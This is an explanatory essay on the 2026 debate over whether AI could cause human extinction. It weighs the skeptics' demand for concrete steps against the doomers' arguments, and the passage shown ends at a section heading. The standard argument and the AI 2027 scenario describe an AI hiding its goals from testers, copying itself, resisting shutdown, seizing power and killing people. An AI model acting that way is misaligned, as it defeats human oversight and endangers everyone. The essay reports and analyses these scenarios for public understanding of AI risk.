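# AI extinction risk: doomers, skeptics and who owes the explanation

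## The two camps and what it means to owe an explanation

The question of whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction reached the general public in September 2026, after AI researchers had argued over it for years. People who fear extinction and people who doubt it disagree about how likely it is and about who has to explain what. The doubters ask for the steps that would lead from today's systems to everyone's death. Those who fear it reply that one can foresee the outcome without knowing the steps, or that the doubters owe an equally detailed account of how humanity survives.

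The question came into the open on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. He wrote that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reported that Hubinger's own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%, and that he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He called the risk from present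 models low. Coxon similarly told CNN that present models might do a lot of damage by hacking but are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Both men were forecasting what machines that do not exist yet would do, so neither could use an existing one to show how it would happen, though newspapers still asked. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) both sorted the fears into two groups, people using a powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of one. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* covered nuclear war, engineered disease and a takeover of the internet. Coxon offered no scenario of his own. He conceded that he needed to work on explaining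 how AI would end humanity, and added that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

That did not satisfy everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, said the post, which by then had over 150 million views, was vague and offered no proof. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, told reporters that the arguments were "sci-fi" and unsound. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, was more sympathetic. She wrote that people can picture the mushroom clouds of a nuclear war or the hospitals of a pandemic, but nobody has lived through losing control of a superintelligence, so people can talk about it while barely imagining anything. She may well be right about the psychology, but that doesn't help much in estimating the risk, since people fail to picture real dangers as well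 as things that will never happen.

### The standard argument

Coxon's short posts left out most of the reasoning behind them. That reasoning is older than the current AI companies. It varies from one author to the next, but the standard argument, in which people lose control of an AI, has five steps.

1. People build AI that is more capable than humans. The argument concerns superintelligence, and not the chatbots now in use. Many of those who worry expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can understand or supervise the process.

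2. The AI pursues goals that people did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment, and it requires no malice on the machine's part. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a very advanced AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the Earth into paper clip factories.

3. People fail to notice this, or they notice and fail to correct it. Developers test and monitor their systems, so the misalignment has to get past them. A capable system might do that by hiding its actions, copying itself to other computers or resisting attempts to shut it down.

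4. The AI gains decisive power, enough that humans can no longer stop it. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, gave the usual reason on the podcast Clearer Thinking: energy, knowledge and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so a very intelligent system will by default disempower whoever is in its way. He was explicit that the AI need not hate anyone.

5. Humans die as a result. The AI might kill people because they could interfere with its plans, or it might use up what they need to live, much as a building project destroys an anthill.

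The last step is easy to overlook, but an AI could hold decisive power and still leave people alive. Hindustan Times described speculation that humans might gradually hand everything over to machines until they cannot steer their own future, or that AI systems might keep them as pets. Writers on the subject call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Someone can accept the first four steps and expect an existential catastrophe, but still doubt that everyone will die.

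An argument of this shape is conjunctive, meaning its conclusion depends on every step holding. Serving guests dinner at eight, for example, requires the shop to have the fish, the oven to work and the cook to get home in time. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to hold. A basement can flood because a pipe bursts, a drain blocks or the river rises, so protecting it from the river isn't enough to keep it dry.

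Skeptics tend to stress the first shape, and people who fear extinction the second. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways all or almost all humans might die into types, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. A terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus would be one such possibility, and it skips the second step because the AI does what its user wants. The two descriptions are compatible, since there can be several routes to extinction, each of them a chain of steps. Refuting one step defeats the argument for any route that depends on it, but the other routes still have to be examined on their own merits. How this affects the final probability is a separate dispute, about whether multiplying probabilities along a chain is misleading.

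### Doomers, skeptics and P(doom)

"Doomer" is often an insult. Used neutrally, it means someone who thinks extinction by AI is likely enough to require drastic action. The label covers a very wide range of views. At one end are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hubinger is much less pessimistic. His figure of somewhat over 10% makes survival much more likely than extinction, and he works for a company that is trying to build the thing he fears. Coxon quit and has suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

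Skeptics think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, or think nobody has made the case for it. These are different positions, and many people who hold one or the other still worry a lot about AI. An essay in the British magazine Prospect that attacks the extinction story also lists harms its author considers real and already visible, including lost jobs, disinformation and the power of AI companies. It cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that rules written for a "future fantasy" distract from governing the technology that exists. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus is somewhere between the camps. In remarks that Talking Points Memo quoted, he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but he found the account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting.

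Other critics question the motives of those who warn about AI. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of stressing AI risks to burden smaller competitors with regulation. That might be true of a company without refuting any of the five steps in the argument. The charge also fits Coxon poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before their shares vest.

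Both camps use a number called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word "comparable" causes many problems. Here are some of the figures people were citing in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the public's discovery that researchers routinely calculate these probabilities.

| Person | Figure | Event | Time limit reported | Reported by |
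|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | NDTV |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom", not further defined | none | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined | none | Axios |

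These people can't be reliably ranked by pessimism, because their statements cover different outcomes, time spans and conditions. Amodei's 25% could include outcomes in which nearly everybody lives, so his probability of extinction might be lower than Hubinger's. The same person would also give a lower probability for the next ten years than for all time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die. He isn't estimating whether anyone will build it, and the death of most people would not be extinction. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic on extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which also covers more than extinction.

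Even when two people mean the same event, their estimates rest on little evidence. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", which presumably includes his own estimate of 10–20%. The figures are decent evidence that well-informed people are worried, but much weaker evidence of how much danger there is. They also don't include an explanation of how a catastrophe would happen, which is what the skeptics were asking for.

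### Burden of proof

Forlini suggested that Coxon's lack of detail might encourage other researchers to speak up without "bearing the burden of proof". The phrase comes from law, where it covers several duties that people outside a courtroom usually treat as one. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor use a murder trial to distinguish these duties.

The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a question worth considering, which is a low standard. In a murder trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence that the accused intentionally killed someone. It doesn't have to anticipate every possible excuse, so an accused who wants to plead self-defense must produce some evidence of it.

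The side with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury by the end of the trial, and loses if they remain unconvinced. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears this burden throughout and must prove its case "beyond reasonable doubt". Once the accused has raised self-defense, the prosecution must disprove that too. In a civil case, the standard is usually "more probable than not".

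The law doesn't assign the tactical burden. It falls on whichever side would probably lose if the evidence stopped at that moment, so it can shift any number of times in one trial while the burden of persuasion stays on the same side.

Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, argue that ordinary disputes have a similar structure. They borrow an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which an owner wants an investor to put money into his property and a rival advises against it. If the investor stays in doubt, he keeps his money, so the owner bears the risk of failing to persuade. The rival need not show that the investment would lose money, but he takes some risk by staying silent, since even a weak argument from the owner might be enough. In Walton and Macagno's dialogue between the two, the owner cites a town planner who expects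 prices to rise, the rival objects that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law, and the owner answers that many other experts agree. The September exchanges went rather like this. Anthropic's people warned, critics called the warning marketing, and defenders could point to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely and who has called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

Walton and Macagno also distinguish a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only casts doubt on it, from a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove. A skeptic who says that Coxon hasn't made his case is dissenting and only needs to show flaws in his argument, while one who says that extinction by AI is very unlikely has made a claim about the future and takes on a burden of proof too. Skeptics often move from the first statement to the second without acknowledging it. Doomers do the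 reverse when they treat every request for detail as a confident prediction that all will be well.

Walton and Macagno were replying to Hahn and Oaksford, who in 2007 criticized the "hasty transference" of legal concepts to everyday argument. The criticism has some force here, because a court must reach a verdict and has rules, set beforehand, about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Two people arguing about AI have no judge or agreed standard, and neither has to reach a verdict, since each can become a little more or less confident instead.

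Much of the AI debate also concerns a burden of explanation, which is the duty to say *how* something would come about and not merely *that* it would. Evidence can establish that something happened without showing how. For example, a bank statement proves that money has left an account, but it doesn't show how a thief got hold of it.

### Three questions that get run together

"You haven't told us how" can be a complaint about any of three matters, and people slide between them in mid-argument.

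One question is who should explain. In a discussion, people who assert something should ordinarily defend it when challenged. That rule applies to Coxon and Hubinger, and also to Yann LeCun, the AI pioneer who founded AMI Labs, when he says that doom from AI is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

Another question is what to believe if nobody can explain the danger. The courtroom is a poor guide here, because a juror can vote to acquit without thinking the accused is innocent. Similarly, a listener whom Coxon fails to convince hasn't learned that humanity is safe. Walton's *Burden of Proof* connects the subject with the argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a claim as true because nobody has refuted it, or as false because nobody has proved it. Both camps may be tempted to argue this way. A missing explanation can still be some evidence against the danger, but how much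 it should lower anyone's estimate depends on whether people could explain a real danger of this sort in advance. The camps flatly disagree about that.

Wigmore's investor can keep his money until he is persuaded. With AI, the default is itself in dispute, because the companies go on building unless someone stops them, and Coxon thinks they should have to justify going on. A person may also think extinction improbable and still want a halt, since, as Axios observed, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Who must prove what before development goes ahead is a policy question, and it can have a different answer from the question of who owes an explanation in an argument. The two are easily mixed, as when Forlini faulted Coxon for offering no proof and also for naming no project to shut down and no law to pass. A complete account of how AI kills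 everyone would meet the first complaint but might not help a legislator decide what to shut down or what law to pass.

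## The skeptics' case that whoever predicts extinction must show the steps

Skeptics demand the steps for several separate reasons, so a good answer to one doesn't answer the others. Some distrust long chains of reasoning on any subject. Others want a physical mechanism or a tested model, or expect this prediction of doom to fail as earlier ones did.

### Ignorance compounds

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made the most general objection in a 2023 email exchange with the commentator Richard Hanania. Hanania explained in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* that the exchange began with his own article about diminishing returns to intelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen then quoted one of Pinker's harsher paragraphs in the blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* and said his own view was not far from Pinker's.

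Pinker wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another, until they are far beyond anything anyone has experienced. He argued that this deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals".

The standard argument for extinction illustrates Pinker's complaint. Nobody knows which goals a superintelligence would have, because people would build it with methods that may not exist yet. Whether its developers would notice bad goals depends on what those goals are and on testing tools that nobody has invented. Whether it could then overpower humanity depends on both of those unknowns, and on the state of the world's armies, laboratories and computer networks in some unknown year. A navigator without landmarks has a similar problem. He works out each position from the previous one, using his speed and heading,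 and his error tends to grow until he sights land. Pinker thinks that people reasoning about superintelligence have gone a very long way without such a check. People dispute whether multiplying probabilities along such a chain gives a fair number, but his complaint applies either way, because someone who refuses to multiply still has to guess at each step.

Pinker also says the reasoning ignores the "countless messy and unanticipatable nuisances of the human and physical world". A superintelligence that decided to build a factory would still need suppliers, spare parts and steady power, and people nearby might question the factory's purpose. A plan to kill everyone would be especially vulnerable to such problems because it would have to work everywhere, including on remote islands, and nobody could rehearse it at full scale.

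Chilson (2026) made much the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He wrote that their extraordinary claim "requires extraordinary evidence" and that they offer a "daisy chain" instead. They are an easier target than Hubinger would be, because Chilson reads them as saying that both superintelligence and the deaths that follow from it are inevitable.

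The best reply is that compounding ignorance should make people unsure, not confident that nothing will happen. A navigator who has lost track of his position has no reason to think the rocks are far away, and a careful one slows down. Real-world complications also hinder everyone, including developers who want to keep a powerful system under control but have tired staff, imperfect tests and competitors in a hurry.

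Long chains of reasoning have also been right before. In 1933, before anyone had seen a nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Leo Szilard worked out that if some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself and could release enormous energy. He didn't know which element would do this, and his early candidates failed. Chemists in Berlin split uranium five years later, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942. But most physicists took the idea seriously only in 1939, when experimenters measured the neutrons coming out of uranium, and that measurement is the sort of landmark Pinker wants.

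His argument is a strong reason to distrust Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of extinction risk, because a person can't be that sure of a conclusion that rests on several guesses. It is a weaker objection to someone who estimates 10% and admits he is guessing.

### The missing mechanism

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, responded in The Conversation that people who speak of extinction need to explain how it could happen.

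The statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war but did not explain how AI would cause extinction, which is what he was asking for. Epidemiologists can explain how a virus passes from one person to another and measure how many of the infected die. People who worry about nuclear war can describe the blast, the fallout and the failed harvests that might follow if soot blocked the sun. Experts disagree about how bad each of these would be, but they know how the harm would happen.

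Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, asked people who worried about extinction to explain how AI could cause it. In June 2023 he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that he still couldn't see how it would happen. In the accounts he heard, either a malicious person used AI to make a biological weapon or an AI wiped people out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. He found these accounts vague and thought they amounted to little more than the claim that it could happen. He added that he couldn't prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy the planet.

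Later that year Ng tried to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to start a pretend nuclear war. He gave it a command that would supposedly trigger one, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. However he worded the request, the model never used the command, and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This was a reasonable check on the crudest version of the paper clip story, in which a machine takes an instruction literally and kills everyone by mistake. We can't learn much from it about the standard argument, which concerns systems far more capable than GPT-4 that might behave well in a test for strategic reasons.

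Demanding a mechanism is useful because people can check one. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. His colleagues could calculate how much energy the reaction would produce and how quickly the hot gas would lose it. They found that the gas would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it, so the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report. If Teller had said only that a bomb of unprecedented power might somehow end the world, the physicists would have had nothing to calculate.

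Knowing the mechanism also helps people decide what to defend. If AI would kill through engineered viruses, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They can't do much with a warning that AI will find some unspecified way to kill people.

Doomers can answer that they have supplied mechanisms. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy contains several. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the AI spreads a dozen quiet biological weapons through major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Killing is arguably the easiest part to explain, since people already know of diseases and weapons that kill in enormous numbers. Cristianini and Ng lack an account of how a computer program comes to control such things, and why it would want to.

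A skeptic who asks for the steps may want a possible route to extinction or a prediction of the actual one. A locksmith can show that a house is easy to break into by pointing out one window, without knowing which window a burglar will choose. If Ng wanted only a possible route, doomers have offered several, and the question is whether any of them would work. If he wanted the actual one, they will say that he is asking them to outguess something smarter than they are, and that they can predict the outcome without knowing the route.

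Teller's case supports the doomers in one respect. He only had to name a way the air might burn, not prove that it would, before the people building the bomb took him seriously and calculated whether it could happen. If Ng and Cristianini are asking doomers for something that definite, their demand is reasonable, but it would be too much to ask for proof before anybody starts checking.

Doomers' jobs in AI don't excuse them from explaining how extinction would happen. Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists hardly questioned the claims of Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that people who make the technology must know best. Training a model teaches a person how models behave, but much less about how viruses spread or how governments respond to an emergency. Ball himself doesn't much want to argue about the probabilities; he objects to a framing that lets the AI industry decide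 what the public debate is about.

### Models, markets and radical uncertainty

Cowen wants something more formal than a story. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world and had found none. Climate scientists and epidemiologists publish models, other researchers attack the assumptions, and everyone can compare the results with data. He invited people who fear AI to do the same.

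Anyone who builds a model has to say what causes what, and by how much. A model also gives other people something to test, which three founders of the AI company Mechanize think is missing. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". When a prediction has no agreed premises and no date, its supporters can always say that the danger is still coming. A reader of a repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Barnett and colleagues would accept only empirical evidence. The reader has a point, because extinction would leave nobody to collect the evidence. But each of the five steps before it can have consequences that people would live to see.

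Economists and computer scientists have published formal work on parts of the problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in a broad class of simple decision problems, most goals lead an optimal agent to keep its options open, which often includes not getting switched off. But the theorem is about perfect optimizers, which the systems companies train are not. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modeled how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, but he assumes a value for the risk rather than deriving it. Nobody has a model that starts with training a neural network and ends with a probability of extinction, so Cowen's complaint is largely correct.

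Cowen also asks people who expect doom, "why don't you short the market?" To short a share is to borrow it and sell it, in the hope of buying it back later at a lower price. People who say they expect a catastrophe but hold ordinary investments may not quite believe what they say. Investors can also profit by spotting a danger early, yet market prices show little sign that they expect the end of the world. Cowen's question was still being discussed in autumn 2026, when Shapira devoted part of the episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to it.

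Someone who shorts the market because they expect extinction can't collect once everyone is dead. They could profit earlier if other investors took fright, but that may never happen. In the *AI 2027* ending, the Dow Jones index passes one million, about twenty times its level in late 2026, before the AI kills everyone, so a short seller who had foreseen the extinction perfectly would have gone bankrupt first.

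High share prices are compatible with an alarming risk of extinction if investors also expect profits to grow faster in the meantime. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate g every year, investors require a return r, and there is a chance d each year that the world ends. The company is then worth roughly 1/(r − g + d) times its yearly profit. With a required return of 7%, growth of 4% and no risk of extinction, that multiple is about 33. A 2% annual risk of extinction lowers it to 20, but if AI also raises growth to 6%, it returns to 33. One segment of Shapira's episode is titled "Liron's Doomer DCF Yields a 20x P/E", a doomer's valuation of shares at twenty times earnings, which is a fairly ordinary level.

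Interest rates are a better test than share prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that the prospect of either a boom or a catastrophe should raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save now if they expect to be rich later or to die. In the standard textbook model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + d + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, d is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Both d and g raise r, so their effects can't cancel out as they do in share prices. Chow and his co-authors concluded from low long-term rates that investors expected neither outcome soon. Shapira, himself a doomer, called his segment on the subject "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

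The test is weak for moderate risks, however. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, so even if every investor agreed with Hubinger, the formula would add only about one percentage point to the interest rate. Rates move by that much for ordinary reasons. The bond market is decent evidence that investors don't share Yampolskiy's view, but little evidence about whether they share Hubinger's.

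Cowen's most ambitious argument is that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology. In a March 2023 essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he pointed out that people at the time of the printing press had no idea where it would lead. He considers extinction by AI a distant possibility, but he thinks the same of every other future that anyone can describe in detail, so he isn't impressed that people can describe this one. He also warned that the longer people discuss the future, the worse it looks to them, because destruction is much easier to picture than how a changed world would work.

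The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days and accused Cowen of what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers see an enormous alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

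Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but it doesn't imply danger either. Cowen could say that extinction is one of a thousand possible futures and deserves a thousandth of the probability. A doomer could say that humanity either survives or it doesn't, and give extinction even odds. Both assign equal probability to each possibility, and their answers differ only because they divide up the future differently. To do better, they need information about AI. Cowen's remark that it is easier to destroy than to create could also support the doomers. If true, it may explain why pessimistic stories come to mind so readily, but it may also mean that a larger share of the possible futures end badly.

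Cowen's two demands also conflict somewhat. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, a formal model of them would be worth very little, and doomers can hardly be blamed for not having one. He could fairly answer that this unpredictability should make doomers less confident, but that applies just as much to anyone who is confident that humanity will be fine.

Uncertainty can also lead to a more cautious conclusion. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) opens with screenwriter William Goldman's line about the film business, "Nobody knows anything", and notes that major reports show no expert consensus on extinction. Yet the editorial asks Congress to fund testing of high-risk models and make companies disclose dangerous capabilities. It therefore avoids Alexander's fallacy of treating a lack of consensus as proof that nothing needs doing.

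### Past technologies and past prophecies

If we know too little about AI itself, history may help. Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, and then consider what is special about the current case. None of the many technologies people have introduced has caused human extinction. People have also predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong every time.

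Hanania and the economist Robin Hanson both argue along these lines. Hanson has debated the subject with Yudkowsky since 2008. He thinks technology has mostly advanced through many modest improvements across many organizations, so he sees little reason to expect one AI system to leap past everyone else before they can react. Hanania accepts that AI will matter a lot, but he gives weight to the poor record of earlier predictions of doom.

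Some of those failures are recent. The writer Andrew Doyle recalls Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that "there will be no humans on Earth by 2026", in order to warn readers against dismissing the AI researchers by that comparison. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays a New York Times essay that treats AI as the latest in a run of public alarms, after climate change and Covid. According to the essay, apocalyptic thinkers draw a rising line and call it the possible fate of humanity, which leaves out a great deal of complicated human behavior. That resembles Pinker's point about the messy world. The essay also grants that some panics will turn out to have been better founded than others.

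The simplest way to estimate a starting probability of extinction from the record of past technologies is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened k times in n trials, and a person knew nothing about it beforehand, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no extinctions from 100 technologies as important as AI, that gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. To get down to one in a million, a skeptic would need to count about a million comparable technologies or have some further reason to think extinction unlikely. The record therefore supports a low estimate but not an extremely low one, and the estimate depends heavily on which inventions are comparable.

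Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that, since our species has lasted some 200,000 years, the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. This long record is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it isn't evidence about dangers that people have only just learned to create.

Doomers answer that AI belongs in a different reference class (the group of similar cases used to estimate a base rate) because a superintelligence, unlike a printing press, might pursue goals. The better comparison, they say, is the arrival of a more capable agent. Neanderthals and other human species died out after modern humans reached their lands, as did many large animals. Skeptics can reply that evolution shaped the creatures in those cases to compete for food and territory, while people will design AI and can choose what to train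 it for.

Neither side can settle the dispute by declaring its own reference class the right one, because a person could give weight to both. Suppose he is 90% sure that AI is like earlier technologies, with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and 10% sure that it is like a more capable species, with a 30% chance. His overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, nearly all of it from the comparison he thinks unlikely. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a safe record of past technologies can't settle the matter. The estimate depends mainly on how likely he thinks AI is to behave like an agent with its own goals, the subject of the first two steps of the standard argument.

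Doomers also reply that anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous that history was. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it can lead people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers.

Philosophers disagree about how much this survivorship bias matters. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could reason that he would have been dead otherwise and unable to notice, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a long run of harmless technologies is some evidence that technologies are mostly harmless, even though only survivors can observe it.

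The shadow also hides only complete extinctions. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, some of them should have killed half of humanity and left survivors to record it, and none has. I think this is the skeptics' best use of history. It is less reassuring about AI than about most dangers, because in the doomers' scenarios the AI acts friendly until it is sure of winning, so there are no near misses to observe.

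### Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026

Most of these arguments came up again in a public quarrel between Pinker and Alexander. On September 20, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough and should now defend his position in a public debate. Alexander, who fears AI, was demanding an explanation as the skeptics usually do.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate six days later. He said that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and he suggested betting on verifiable predictions rather than on who persuades an audience. He apologized for any offense but stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios, beginning with the paper clip maximizer, are preposterous. Alexander agreed in his reply that debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one because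 he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable, and he would have liked to read it back to Pinker and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

Pinker wrote that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

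Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He said his argument needed nothing more philosophical than that. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than both a short, fat man and a tall, thin one, even if people can argue about which man is bigger.

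Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. Alexander also cited studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Hanania had raised a related worry with Pinker in 2023, suggesting that arguments about g might have primed people to imagine that every species, and machines too, can be placed on one scale.

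Alexander has the stronger argument on whether models can become more intelligent overall, but Pinker's objection was broader. A common factor shows that abilities rise together across the models people have built so far, but it doesn't show how much a mind could achieve by thinking without experimental results. A superintelligence might design a thousand drugs in an afternoon and still have to wait to find out which ones poison people. Even if Alexander is right about all of this, he has defended only the first of the five steps.

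Alexander was harsher about Pinker's record. In 2022 the two were in a debate where Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two already on a table. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that models still struggled to infer that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies. Alexander concluded that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has given a good reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability.

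Pinker has conceded part of this. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese account of a report by the technology site The Decoder, says he admitted that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had been warning about it.

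The second admission may matter more than the first. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker called the doom scenarios self-refuting, partly because they require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. That combination is easier to believe if companies release powerful systems recklessly. In the *AI 2027* ending, the developers don't even have to skip the tests, because the AI behaves well until they appear to have solved alignment.

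Pinker's other main objection, according to IT之家, is that scenarios like the paper clip maximizer confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume a machine that frantically pursues a single goal. He had argued in the book that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that evolution gave humans both intelligence and a desire for power, but engineers needn't build that desire into a machine. He added that a system intelligent enough to take over the world would surely understand what people meant when they asked for paper clips.

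This is a good answer to films about robots that hate their makers, but the standard argument doesn't depend on hatred or ambition. In the passage of *AI 2027* that Alexander helped to write, the AI kills the remaining humans because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels. An AI could also know exactly what people want and still have been trained, by accident, to pursue something else. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals even helps the doomers here, since it means that greater intelligence won't by itself make a machine's goals kinder. He can still fairly ask why training would produce goals so far from the intended ones, and answering him requires evidence.

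Pinker and Alexander are closer on what to do than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker thinks talk of doomsday doesn't help with the dangers he considers real.

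In November, Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He began by quoting the extermination scene from *AI 2027* under the heading "Really? Really?", applying Alexander's taunt to Alexander's own scenario. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander gave the higher figure in 2023 and 20% in June 2026.

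The scene does sound far-fetched, with its chemical spray and its drones hunting survivors in bunkers, but showing that it is improbable doesn't show that Alexander's 20% is too high, because that figure covers every way in which AI might kill everyone. Pinker also pointed out that the forecasters had named 2027 as their most likely year, then about six weeks away, although he acknowledged that their median estimates were somewhat later. Even in the scenario, the killing doesn't come until mid-2030. If 2027 passes without a superintelligence, the forecasters' most likely date will have been wrong. Pinker will then have a verifiable prediction of the kind he asked for, but it will be about how fast AI improves, not whether it kills anyone.

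## The case that the outcome can be predicted without the steps

Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that they owe anyone a step-by-step account of how AI would cause human extinction. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, much as a spectator can know who will win a chess game without knowing the moves.

### Knowing the winner without the moves

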